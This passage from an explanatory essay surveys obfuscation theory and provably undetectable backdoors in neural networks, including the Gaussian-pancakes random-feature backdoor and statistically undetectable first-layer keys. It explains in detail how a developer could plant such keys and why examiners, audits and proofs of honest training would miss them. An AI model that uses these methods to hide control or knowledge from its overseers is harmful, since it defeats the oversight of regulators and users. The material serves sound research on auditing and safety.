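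For efficient obfuscators, the theorem holds without assuming that one-way functions exist. If an efficient obfuscator existed, it could obfuscate a program that returns one secret bit on one secret input. The function from the secrets to the obfuscated program would be easy to compute and hard to reverse, so it would be one-way. The theorem would then apply and show that the obfuscator cannot exist.

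### Every working copy gives up the original

So far the reader has learned one bit, whether the code contains C or Z. Barak and colleagues add another part to the program that returns the complete listing of D and a random string r on input a, and zeros on any other input. A reader who has recovered a through the gate-by-gate procedure can now run C to get b and the new part to get D and r, which is everything the original source code contained. They call such programs unobfuscatable because a reader can reconstruct the original from any efficient program that computes the same function, in time roughly quadratic in the copy's running time. A questioner can't even tell r from a fresh random string.

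The string r is the closest thing in the proof to a hidden payload. It is k bits long, but the argument would work just as well for a longer string, because someone querying the program almost never finds the input that makes it output r.

This version of the impossibility result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and even if it only has to hide a single bit from a single reader whose method its designer knows in advance. It also holds if the scrambled program makes occasional mistakes. Suppose that on each input the scrambled program gives the wrong output with probability at most ε, over the obfuscator's random choices. Barak and colleagues adjust the family so that the reader still recovers the source with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k), where p is some polynomial.

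They left open whether an obfuscator could exist if the scrambled program only had to agree with the original on most inputs from some particular distribution. Such an obfuscator would be enough for a developer whose model has to work on ordinary prompts. The reader's messages to D consist of encrypted bits, which look nothing like ordinary use, and a program that went wrong on exactly those messages would defeat the procedure.

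### Which way the theorem cuts

Most directly, the theorem helps examiners. No standard tool works for every program, so a developer can't simply apply one and claim to have proved that the weights reveal no more than queries would. For some programs, an examiner with white-box access to any working version can extract a secret that no efficient examiner could learn through black-box queries.

However, the theorem doesn't help an examiner with a particular suspicious model. It shows that for every obfuscator there is some program it fails to obfuscate, which is much weaker than showing that every program leaks. The developer chooses the program and would avoid one that leaks.

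The theorem limits what a certificate based on questioning a model can establish. If a model computes one of the unobfuscatable functions, and r is the knowledge at issue, then r is absent relative to efficient black-box extractors at any non-negligible threshold. It is present relative to efficient white-box extractors, because the reconstruction procedure always recovers it. A certificate based on questioning would therefore be true for black-box extractors but would not cover white-box ones. This matters if somebody later steals or publishes the weights, because people who could only question the model can then read its code and extract r, and the developer could not have prevented this by scrambling the model beforehand.

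Barak and colleagues prove that some programs contain a secret that anyone with the code can read, but that stays hidden from anyone who can only query the program. This is almost the reverse of proving that a model can hide knowledge from every efficient test, though the theorem is easy to misread that way. Proving that something can stay hidden from a reader of the code requires constructing a way to hide it and proving that the construction works, which an impossibility theorem for obfuscators can't do.

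### Does it matter that the programs are contrived?

Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". The leak depends on D, which contains the secret pair and tests any program it is given. A bad-faith developer who wants to hide b would include C and leave D out, and nobody has a reason to put both in a chatbot or a loan model.

Barak and colleagues reply that the same trick works inside programs that people do want to scramble. One hope for obfuscation was a general way to turn secret-key encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks messages, into public-key encryption, where anyone can lock them. A user would publish a scrambled copy of the locking program. Diffie and Hellman proposed something similar in 1976. Barak and colleagues show that if secure secret-key schemes exist at all, then there are some for which anyone with a working copy of the locking program can recover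 the key.

They do the same for digital signatures. Take an ordinary signature scheme with signing key SK and an unobfuscatable program U with secret string r. The new signature on a message m has three parts:

(the ordinary signature on m, U(m), SK ⊕ r),

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that knowing r is enough to undo it. Someone who only sees signatures sees the key masked by what looks like random noise. Someone with any program that produces these signatures can rebuild U, read off r and unmask the key. If the dishonest company Snoogle used such a scheme and sent its customers a scrambled signing program, instead of signing their loan applications itself, it would be giving them the backdoor key.

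These schemes are also contrived, as the masked key shows, and the result doesn't mean that every scheme leaks. In any public-key encryption scheme, the locking program is already safe to publish. Barak and colleagues rule out a method that would work on every secure scheme regardless of its details.

The example also doesn't need elaborate computation. Assuming that factoring is hard, Barak and colleagues fit the whole family into circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. A threshold gate is the simplest model of an artificial neuron, so fairly shallow neural networks include programs that nobody can obfuscate in this sense.

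*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extends the impossibility to natural programs, but under a more demanding definition of obfuscation in which the reader and the simulator receive some side information. The result covers function families in which no efficient tester can distinguish a member from a function with random values on some set of inputs. These include all pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) and common encryption and signature schemes.

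Part of the argument uses witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated puzzle can open it. Here the puzzle is to produce a program, no larger than the scrambled one, that gives the function's correct values on a certain set of inputs. A random bit is locked with this puzzle and given out as side information. Anyone who has the scrambled program can recover the bit, because that program is itself a solution. Someone who can only query the function can collect the values but can't compress them into a program that small, so they can't recover the bit. Therefore no obfuscator for such a family of functions can be a virtual black box against someone who has the scrambled program and arbitrary side information.

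Someone who knows the function has to supply that lock. Bitansky and colleagues remove this requirement by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker guarantee that the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs computing the same function are hard to tell apart. Under this assumption, side information that depends only on the publicly known family of functions is enough to break the virtual black-box property. Indistinguishability obfuscation, if it exists, therefore rules out virtual black-box obfuscation for more programs.

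They also object that the original definition requires a simulator to exist for each reader but doesn't require anyone to be able to find it, which is close to Rogaway's complaint about hash functions. The same impossibility results apply if a single simulator, given the reader's code, has to work for every reader.

The side information has a very specific form, and an examiner with a suspicious model can't expect anyone to supply it. The result limits what a developer can prove about an obfuscated program, but it doesn't give the examiner a way to read one.

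### Rice's theorem and its efficient versions

People who doubt that anyone can verify software often cite Henry Rice's 1951 theorem that no algorithm correctly decides any non-trivial semantic property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Some input makes this program print the recipe" is such a property.

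The theorem concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory and inputs of any length. It doesn't apply to a model of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length. Chapman and Williams (2021) point out in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* that one can list a circuit's output on all 2ⁿ inputs in finite time and read any semantic property off the list. The list is far too long for any real model, so the useful question is what an examiner can decide efficiently.

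Rice's theorem does not carry over directly to efficient algorithms on circuits, because some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits can be decided efficiently. For example, running a circuit once shows whether it outputs 0 on the all-zero input. Barak and colleagues noticed that this test doesn't need the circuit's code. They conjectured that any semantic property an efficient algorithm can decide from a circuit's code can also be decided efficiently from queries and the circuit's size. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. If it holds, reading a model's weights gives an examiner no decisive advantage on any question about behaviour when the method must work for all circuits.

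Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis, and Chapman and Williams still described it as a major open problem in 2021. A proof would also show that P differs from NP. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1. Someone who can only query a circuit with n input bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries, because there may be only one such input and it could be anywhere. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could solve the problem from the circuit's code, and the hypothesis would be false.

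Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, give evidence that the hypothesis would also be hard to refute. They consider properties that are hard for questioners because some simple function gains or loses the property if its value changes on any one of exponentially many inputs. They prove that if an efficient reader could decide such a property from the code, circuits of subexponential size could solve satisfiability for small circuits, which would be a major surprise. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if satisfiability has a somewhat efficient algorithm.

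Looking for a trigger is a satisfiability problem, since the examiner asks whether any input makes the model release the answer. An efficient detector that worked on every circuit would solve satisfiability in general. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* belongs to a line of work on a related question, how many inputs a circuit accepts. Deciding whether that number meets a given non-trivial condition is also hard in general. These results concern the worst case, though. A bad-faith developer needs a model that is hard to inspect but whose trigger the developer knows, and the hardness of satisfiability doesn't by itself provide one.

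Barak and colleagues refuted a relaxed version of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm only has to be right on circuits from a stated collection. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. The collection is the circuits that compute their unobfuscatable functions, and the task is to find the first bit of r. Anyone with the code can recover r, whichever version of the code they have, while someone who can only query the circuit can guess the bit hardly better than a coin toss. An examiner who knows that a model belongs to some restricted collection may therefore gain a great deal from the weights.

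Chapman and Williams prove versions of the hypothesis for examiners with little computing power. Suppose an examiner of some weak type could decide a semantic property from the code. Let C₁ be a circuit that has the property, C₂ a circuit that lacks it, and f a function that is too hard for examiners of this type to compute. For any input y, we can write a circuit, without knowing f(y), that computes f(y) and then behaves like C₁ if the result is 1 and like C₂ if it is 0. The examiner's verdict on this circuit would reveal f(y), which contradicts the choice of f. The argument shows that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of general circuits. Real examiners are much stronger than this, but the argument shows how a program can hide its properties from an examiner without any cryptographic key, just by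 doing computations that the examiner can't do.

### What a developer can still hide perfectly

The impossibility theorem does not rule out perfect obfuscation of narrower families of programs. The trivial case is functions that a questioner can learn completely. The best-known useful case is the point function, which outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, as a password check does. Barak and colleagues note that earlier constructions, from 1997 and 1998, amount to a form of obfuscation for point functions, and that later work extended them to generalisations. Other researchers obfuscated a program that converts messages encrypted for one person into messages encrypted for another, under a related definition adapted to cryptographic uses. By 2014, according to Bitansky and colleagues, researchers had perfect obfuscators only for "restricted (and mostly simple) classes of programs",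 and they had no general account of which programs can be perfectly obfuscated.

Even the simplest of these can help a developer hide a trigger. Suppose that an obfuscator for point functions also covers the program that outputs 0 on every input. Someone who can only run the programs can't tell the all-zero program from a point function with a random secret input, because both output only zeros on any feasible set of inputs. By the virtual black-box property, someone reading the obfuscated code can't tell them apart either. An examiner who found such code could see that it might be a password check, but not whether it accepts any password.

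## Can something stay hidden from an examiner who reads every weight?

Scrambled code in a model gives an examiner reason for suspicion, even if nobody can work out what the code does. To avoid suspicion, a developer needs backdoored weights that look like those an honest developer would have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such weights exist for some small networks, assuming certain problems that cryptographers already rely on are hard.

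White-box undetectability differs from the black-box version only in that the efficient tester receives the complete description of the model. The tester must still have only a negligible advantage in telling Backdoor's models from Train's. A tester who has the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that meets this definition is also black-box undetectable. The signature backdoor doesn't meet it, because a tester can look for the signature check.

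If Train always produced the same weights from the same data, an examiner with the data could repeat the training and compare the results weight by weight. But most training methods use random numbers, at least to set the initial weights, so an honest developer could end up with any of a vast number of models. A dishonest developer may be able to pass off a tampered model as one of these.

### A secret direction in the random weights

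The main construction of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. The developer draws the weights of the hidden layer at random and never trains them. Each unit i has a list g_i of d random weights, one for each number in the input x, all drawn from the normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives ⟨g_i, x⟩. It then adds a random number b_i between 0 and 1 and takes a cosine. The developer trains only the output weights w_i, and the model's label is

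h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ).

This cosine stays the same if the quantity in the inner brackets grows by a whole number, and it changes sign if the quantity grows by a whole number plus one half. For example, if the quantity is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81, and adding 3.5 to the quantity makes the cosine about −0.81.

Suppose a vector s makes ⟨g_i, s⟩ very close to a whole number plus one half for every unit i. Adding s to any input x adds ⟨g_i, s⟩ inside each cosine, which changes the sign of every cosine. The weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever the output weights are, and the label flips. (Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is never extremely close to zero, so small errors don't matter.) In a network with thousands of units, nobody would find such an s by luck, so the dishonest developer first picks s as the backdoor key, then draws the hidden weights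 from a distribution that guarantees this property. The rest of the training is honest. Since the argument works for any output weights, it also covers methods that choose them to make the classifier provably robust.

Along the direction of s, the dishonest weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so the distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes". If d is 10,000 and s has length 2√d, or 200, the layers are 1/200 apart. An examiner who plotted the weights along that direction would see about 800 narrow spikes between −2 and 2 instead of a smooth bell curve. Along almost any other direction the spikes blur together and the plot looks like a bell curve, and in 10,000 dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

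Existing detectors often look for a direction in which some quantity has unusually high variance. That doesn't work here, because the layers are so thin and close together that the variance along s is almost exactly 1, as it is in every other direction.

### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof that no efficient detector exists relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang defined in 2021. Someone picks a secret direction u in d dimensions and hands out many pairs (y, z), where each y is a list of d normally distributed numbers. In the honest version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the rigged version,

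z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where γ is a known number of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that we keep only the fractional part. The task is to tell which version the pairs came from.

If we keep only the pairs in which z is close to one half, the y's from each version form one of the two kinds of hidden layer. In the honest version, z is unrelated to y, so the y's we keep are still ordinary random weights. In the rigged version, the y's we keep are those for which γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half, so they are backdoored weights with the key s = γu.

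Suppose somebody had an efficient detector for backdoored networks. Given pairs of unknown origin, they could keep the ones with z near one half, use their y's as a hidden layer, train the output weights honestly and run the detector on the finished network. The result would reveal where the pairs came from. This reduction works for any efficient detector, even one with access to the training data and every weight.

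Bruna and colleagues had already proved that anyone who can tell the two versions apart can solve hard problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points we can reach by adding and subtracting whole copies of some given vectors. The vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13), for instance, are both fairly long, but 13 copies of the first minus 8 copies of the second is (1, 0), which has length 1. Finding short vectors is quick in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds of dimensions, even approximately. Their proof turns a method for telling the versions apart into a quantum algorithm for the lattice problems, so the theorem assumes that quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently either. The encryption standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers depend on similar assumptions.

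Because the reduction also covers the worst case, a detector that worked only moderately well on randomly generated backdoors would give an efficient way to solve the underlying problem on every lattice, including the hardest ones. The reduction is stronger evidence of undetectability than the failure of existing detectors, which may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one.

The theorem describes what happens as d, the number of values in the input, grows, so it may give little protection at a particular size. Goldwasser and colleagues want the key to change only a few of the input's numbers, so they hide the layers in a random subset of the coordinates. For an input of a million numbers, the key might change 1,000 of them, and the proof then depends on a lattice problem in about 1,000 dimensions. For a small image with 784 pixels, the same recipe changes 28 pixels, and lattice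 problems in 28 dimensions are easy to solve. The proof therefore doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor in a network that takes such small images, even if nobody has a practical detector.

The key is also easy to steal. The altered input is x + s, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to find s and use it on any other input. In the loan example, one customer of Snoogle could use it to set up a rival service. With the signature backdoor, leaked examples don't help a thief, but an examiner who reads the weights can see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

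They also sketch a variant for networks made of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The model answers yes if the average output of its units exceeds a threshold. The dishonest developer draws the units' weights so that they vary more along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the input's numbers. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average and turns a no into a yes. The backdoor cannot make the opposite change.

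Detecting the extra variance is a problem called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard if a conjecture about random graphs is true. Suppose that any two of n people know each other with probability one half, and that somebody may have added a group of far fewer than √n people who all know one another. The conjecture is that no efficient method can tell whether the group is there. Because the vector the key holder adds has to be longer than the input itself, the variant is mostly useful for showing that the approach isn't tied to cosines.

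### A proof that the right program ran is not enough

In the random-feature construction, the dishonest developer uses the prescribed program and data and changes only the random numbers. This matters because one natural safeguard is to make the developer prove that it followed the rules. Cryptographers have methods, known as verifiable computation, that let someone who has done a long calculation convince others that the result is correct without making them repeat it. A bank could demand such a proof that Snoogle ran exactly the agreed training program on the agreed data.

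Snoogle could supply a valid proof and still hold a key. The program takes random numbers as input, and the proof shows that the program processed its inputs correctly, not that those numbers were drawn at random. Asking Snoogle to reveal them doesn't help, because they are the hidden-layer weights, and the theorem holds even when the tester can see those. Any efficient statistical test that could tell them from truly random numbers would solve the lattice problem. So the proof would also have to cover how the numbers were drawn.

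Someone other than the developer could plant the backdoor. The key doesn't depend on the training data, so that person could choose it and draw matching hidden weights before the data exist. A supplier of random-number software could do this to a developer who then trains the model in good faith and truthfully reports every step. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar problem in cryptography, where Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random-number generator, turned out to have a backdoor.

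An honest developer's records of data and code therefore don't rule out a backdoor of this kind, but they do narrow down where it could be. If an examiner has confirmed the code and data, the remaining uncertainty is whether a list of supposedly random numbers is really random, which is a much smaller concern than the whole of training.

### Hiding from an examiner with unlimited computing power

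Gaussian pancakes are hidden only from efficient testers. Someone with unlimited time could try every direction, to a fine enough precision, and find the spikes. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that even this tester would almost always miss. Their networks can have many layers, but they must meet three constraints:

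1. The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries come from the normal distribution, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. If two points entering them are a distance t apart, the outputs are between αt and βt apart, for some fixed positive α and β.
3. The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

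The backdoor key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which all m entries of Az are almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to an input x hardly changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the small difference by much. So the key holder can change every number in the input and get almost the same output. Adding a multiple of z also has little effect, so the key holder can add a pattern that a person would see but that barely affects the model's output. In the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a small change in the input produces a large change in the output.

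To find z from A when A has a single row, we put a plus or a minus in front of each number so that the total is nearly zero. For the row (1.37, 0.42, 0.95), the signs +, −, − give exactly zero. With m rows, the same signs have to balance every row. If fractions were allowed, linear algebra would quickly find an exact solution, because A has more columns than rows. Restricting z to whole numbers makes the problem hard. It also stops anyone from producing two nearly identical outputs by submitting two inputs that differ only in the hundredth decimal place.

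The dishonest developer chooses z first and then draws each row of A from the normal distribution on the condition that it balances. An honestly drawn matrix almost always has keys of this quality too, so the existence of a key doesn't show that someone planted it. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs, and if every row must balance to within about √n/2^(n/m), with a suitable constant, a large number of those lists satisfy the condition for a typical honest matrix, though the honest developer doesn't know any of them.

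Bogdanov and colleagues show that their procedure produces each matrix with probability proportional to the number of lists that balance it. If every matrix had the same number of such lists, the backdoored matrices would follow exactly the same distribution as the honest ones. The number varies a little, and most of the proof bounds this variation.

The measure of detectability here is total variation distance, the largest difference that any test, however much computing power it uses, can have between the rate at which it flags backdoored models and the rate at which it flags honest ones. For this construction the distance is about √(m/n), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces n = 1,000,000 numbers to m = 1,000, the distance is about √0.001, or 0.0316, ignoring those factors. An examiner who uses the best possible test on an even mix of honest and backdoored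 models then guesses right with probability (1 + 0.0316)/2, or about 51.6 percent. The logarithmic factor could raise the distance to about 0.08 and the success rate to 54 percent.

In the earlier bound on what a passed test is worth, the advantage e is now about 0.03, so a test that passes 95 percent of honest models also passes at least 92 percent of backdoored ones. This limit is much weaker than the 4 in 10¹⁵ for signatures, but it holds for every test and requires no unproved assumption.

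Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of all the entries in A. The sum tends to be slightly smaller for a backdoored matrix, because each row has to balance against z and so has slightly less freedom than an honest row. In the example, the sum averages about 1,000,000,000 for honest matrices and about 1,000 less for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 45,000 by chance. An examiner who uses this test on an even mix of honest and backdoored matrices guesses right about 50.4 percent of the time. To establish with 95 percent confidence whether a developer was planting keys in its models, the examiner would need about 22,000 of them, all with independently drawn first layers.

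This efficient test has an advantage that shrinks only like √(m/n), which cryptographers don't count as negligible, so the backdoor isn't white-box undetectable by the standard definition. Bogdanov and colleagues use a different definition, which only requires the distance to shrink towards zero as the model grows but allows the tester unlimited computing power. The difference hardly matters to a regulator with one model to approve, because a test that is right 50.4 percent of the time is as useless in practice as guessing.

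An examiner with unlimited computing power could list every z that balances A, but could do the same for an honest model. The difference is whether the developer knows a z on the list, and the weights barely reflect that. Someone who knows such a z can prove it by revealing it, since anyone can then run the model on z and on a row of zeros and see that the outputs are almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this to prove who trained a model. An honest developer has no comparable way to prove that it knows no such z.

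### What the key is worth

A backdoor that nobody can detect is harmless if it gives its owner no power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as δ₁/δ₀. Here δ₀ is the largest gap between the model's outputs on an input before and after the key holder alters it. δ₁ is a gap so small that an efficient algorithm without the key has only a negligible chance of finding any two inputs whose outputs are that close. The backdoor is meaningful only if its strength is greater than 1.

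For their own construction, they prove that the strength is at least about

(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / (√n · √m),

again assuming that lattice problems are hard. In the example, n/m is 1,000, so the formula gives around 10²⁹⁶ before the factor α/β, which reflects the distortion in the later layers. That factor can be large. A common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, can shrink distances by a factor of 100 in each layer, so ten layers might cost a factor of 10²⁰. The guarantee also depends on strong compression. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 1,000, the formula gives about 0.3 and so promises nothing.

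Strengths like 10²⁹⁶ are out of reach in practice because they require every entry of Az to be around 10⁻²⁹⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps at most about 16 significant digits of each weight, so rounding would leave far larger entries. These would still be tiny compared with what other people could achieve. A random list of signs gives entries of about 1,000, and the best known efficient algorithm gets them down to around 30.

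The backdoored matrix isn't quite an honest one, so showing that it doesn't give away the key takes a separate argument. Bogdanov and colleagues show that if an efficient attacker finds a near-collision in backdoored models with probability p, the same attacker succeeds on honest models with probability of roughly p² or more. Under the lattice assumption, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of succeeding on honest models, so p² must be negligible, and therefore p is too.

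In their 2022 work, Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse whether somebody without the key could do as well as somebody with it. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, under their own definition, the lattice-based backdoor from that work has a strength of less than one, so an efficient attacker without the key can outperform someone who has it. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

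The formula for the network suggests how this could happen. The key s has length 2√d, or about 63 if it involves 1,000 coordinates. But moving an input by a distance of 1 in almost any direction adds a random amount of about the same size inside every cosine, and the result is almost unrelated to the original. Trying a few random shifts of length 1 should therefore often flip the label, with a much smaller change than the key requires. Unlike random shifts, the key reverses the score on every input at the first attempt.

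This correction doesn't affect the proof that no efficient examiner can tell whether the network has a key, but it does change what the bank should worry about. A loan model that anyone can fool is a bad model whether or not Snoogle has a key. An examiner could reject the model for that reason without determining whether it contains a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried their construction on a small scale. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing, to turn each image into a list of numbers that places similar items close together. The frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the network could still learn useful things under the constraints. The key holder could alter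 a picture of an ankle boot so that the network placed it much closer to the original than to another boot.

However, √(256/784) is about 0.57, which would allow a perfect test to be right nearly 79 percent of the time even without the logarithmic factor. The paper doesn't calculate the actual distance for this network. Its experiment, presented as a proof of concept, shows that the backdoor works, but at this size the theorem gives little assurance that it is hidden.

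In another test, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. For the planted key, the length of Az was around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three other algorithms was between 0.03 and 0.13. The backdoor's strength was therefore roughly a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees at this size. The developer can reach this strength by requiring better balance than honest matrices normally allow, but then the backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close to honest ones, and a tester with unlimited time could tell them apart. They think efficient testers would still fail, but haven't proved it.

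### How far the theorems reach

These theorems don't cover the kind of models most developers build. The 2022 constructions have a single hidden layer, which training never changes. Developers usually start from random weights and adjust all of them over many rounds of training, which might well destroy the delicate spacing of the pancakes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive further training.

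Bogdanov and colleagues allow many trained layers after the first, but the first has to stay frozen. Their second constraint rules out any later layer that reduces the number of values, because such a layer sends some distinct points to the same output. An image classifier with ten categories needs such a layer at the end, so their experiment produces lists of numbers instead of category labels. The first layer of a large language model is normally trained along with the rest, so the theorem doesn't apply to these models as they stand. Other work from 2026 claims to extend undetectable backdoors to modern image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees. For example, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes only that no efficient detector has a constant advantage, so a detector whose advantage shrinks slowly as the model grows could still exist.

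Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on how honest developers train their models. A frozen random layer raises no suspicion if honest developers use one too. If a regulator's baseline is a method that changes every layer during training, a layer of untouched random weights would stand out, and the regulator could refuse the model without proving that it contains a backdoor. Refusing an obfuscated model is harder, because the developer can say it scrambles its code to protect trade secrets. But a developer could still defend a frozen random layer by arguing that random features save computation or make a model more robust.

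For claims about missing knowledge, the most important limit of these results is that the key lets its holder control the model but not learn anything from it. In both the 2022 and the 2026 constructions, the key is a direction in the space of inputs, which the holder can use to reverse a loan decision or make the model overlook a pattern. The theorems therefore show that an examiner who has every weight and the training data can't always find out whether a developer has kept some control over the model's behaviour. They don't show that a model can contain a recipe that a key holder can extract and the examiner can't. A recipe takes up thousands of bits, which the developer would have to store in the weights in a form that the key holder can read and that the examiner can't tell from the weights of an honest model. The proofs don't cover this, because they only show how to hide one direction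 in a layer of random numbers.

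## Can a whole body of knowledge be hidden, and not just a trigger?

A developer can hide the contents of a manual by encrypting it before storing it in a language model's weights. A manual of 50,000 words takes up about 2.4 million bits, or about 0.002 percent of the 112 billion bits in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights. An examiner who has every weight but not the key learns nothing about the text except roughly how long it is. But the examiner can still see that the encrypted manual is there, as with the encrypted answer in the password example, and can also see the circuit that decrypts it.

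Encrypted text could go unnoticed in one kind of model, the random-feature network. Honest developers fill one layer of such a network with random numbers, and the output of a good cipher looks random. A dishonest developer could therefore derive that layer from the encrypted manual, and no efficient examiner could tell. This is an inference from the definition of a good cipher, and the model would only store the manual, not output it. A reader would need the weights, the key and a separate decryption program, and the developer could just as easily send that reader the file. A model that outputs the manual in response to a prompt needs working parts that do so, and hiding those parts from someone who reads every weight calls for obfuscation.

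### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues, who proved that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, proposed a weaker goal in the same paper. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is an efficient procedure O that rewrites a circuit without changing its output on any input. For any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function, and for every efficient tester A, the difference

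|Pr[A answers 1 given O(C₀)] − Pr[A answers 1 given O(C₁)]|

must be negligible. For example, "x AND (y OR z)" and "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)" always give the same result. The first uses two gates and the second three, so we add an idle gate to the first. After obfuscation, no efficient reader can tell which version the programmer wrote.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this definition. It relied on a reader who could tell a program containing a password check from one that returns only zeros. Those programs compute different functions, so the iO guarantee doesn't cover them. In the stronger version of the proof, a reader recovers the secret from every working copy of a program. But equivalent copies reveal the same secret, so recovering it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

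An obfuscator may meet this guarantee and still hide very little. Barak and colleagues described one that goes through all circuits in a fixed order, starting with the smallest, and outputs the first that computes the right function. Equivalent circuits produce the same output, so even a reader with unlimited time can't tell which one went in. But that output may be a short, clean program that is easier to read than the original. The search is far too slow to use unless P equals NP.

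*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives an example of iO for ordered decision diagrams, which are simple programs that read their input bits once, in a fixed order. Each diagram has a unique smallest equivalent, which a known algorithm finds efficiently, so replacing a diagram with its smallest equivalent is a perfect iO for these programs. A password check can be written as such a diagram, and anyone can read the password off the smallest version.

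### Why no other method hides more

Goldwasser and Rothblum nevertheless show that an efficient iO hides as much as any obfuscator can at a given size. They call an obfuscator best-possible if, for every efficient learner L, there is an efficient simulator S such that

L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are computationally indistinguishable

whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function. Whatever anyone can learn from the obfuscated program, they could then have learned from any equivalent program of that size.

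To prove this, let S obfuscate C₂ with O and run L on the result. By the definition of iO, O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable. Since L is efficient, its outputs on them must also be indistinguishable, because otherwise L could be used to tell O(C₁) and O(C₂) apart. O must be efficient because S has to run it.

Suppose a bad-faith developer has a secret scrambling technique that hides a backdoor well but makes the model three times as large. Padding the original model to that size and applying an iO would hide the backdoor at least as well because, by the argument above, anything a reader could extract from the iO version they could also extract from the scrambled one. This guarantee is only relative, though. If every program that computes a function reveals some secret, as Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable programs do, the best possible obfuscation reveals it too.

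### What current constructions assume and cost

Nobody has proved that efficient iO exists. For years, every proposal depended on newly invented mathematical objects. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that uses only problems cryptographers had already studied at length. It needs four assumptions:

1. Learning With Errors: it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when every equation contains a small random error.
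2. Learning Parity with Noise: it is still hard when most equations are exact and a random few are wrong.
3. Some pseudorandom generator is so simple that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
4. A version of the assumption behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange holds in certain groups.

All four assumptions must hold against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time, and a large quantum computer would break the fourth. Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues (2020), in *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO*, avoid the fourth assumption by relying on Learning With Errors plus an extra assumption about encryption schemes that encrypt their own keys. They think the result may withstand quantum attacks. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists other such candidates, including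 a 2025 proposal based partly on a new variant of Learning With Errors. Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, report several attacks on one such variant, evasive LWE, though they know of none on the particular encryption scheme they discuss.

iO "remains far from practical", according to Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, a paper they last revised in June 2026. Many schemes start from functional encryption, where a special key reveals one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The usual conversion into an obfuscator repeats the encryption for every input bit inside the obfuscated program. Suegami and colleagues replace the repeated encryption with matrix multiplications and estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, a factor of about 3 × 10³⁵. Decryption, which they left in place, now takes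 up nearly all the running time. Their proof also relies on evasive LWE and on a new assumption of their own.

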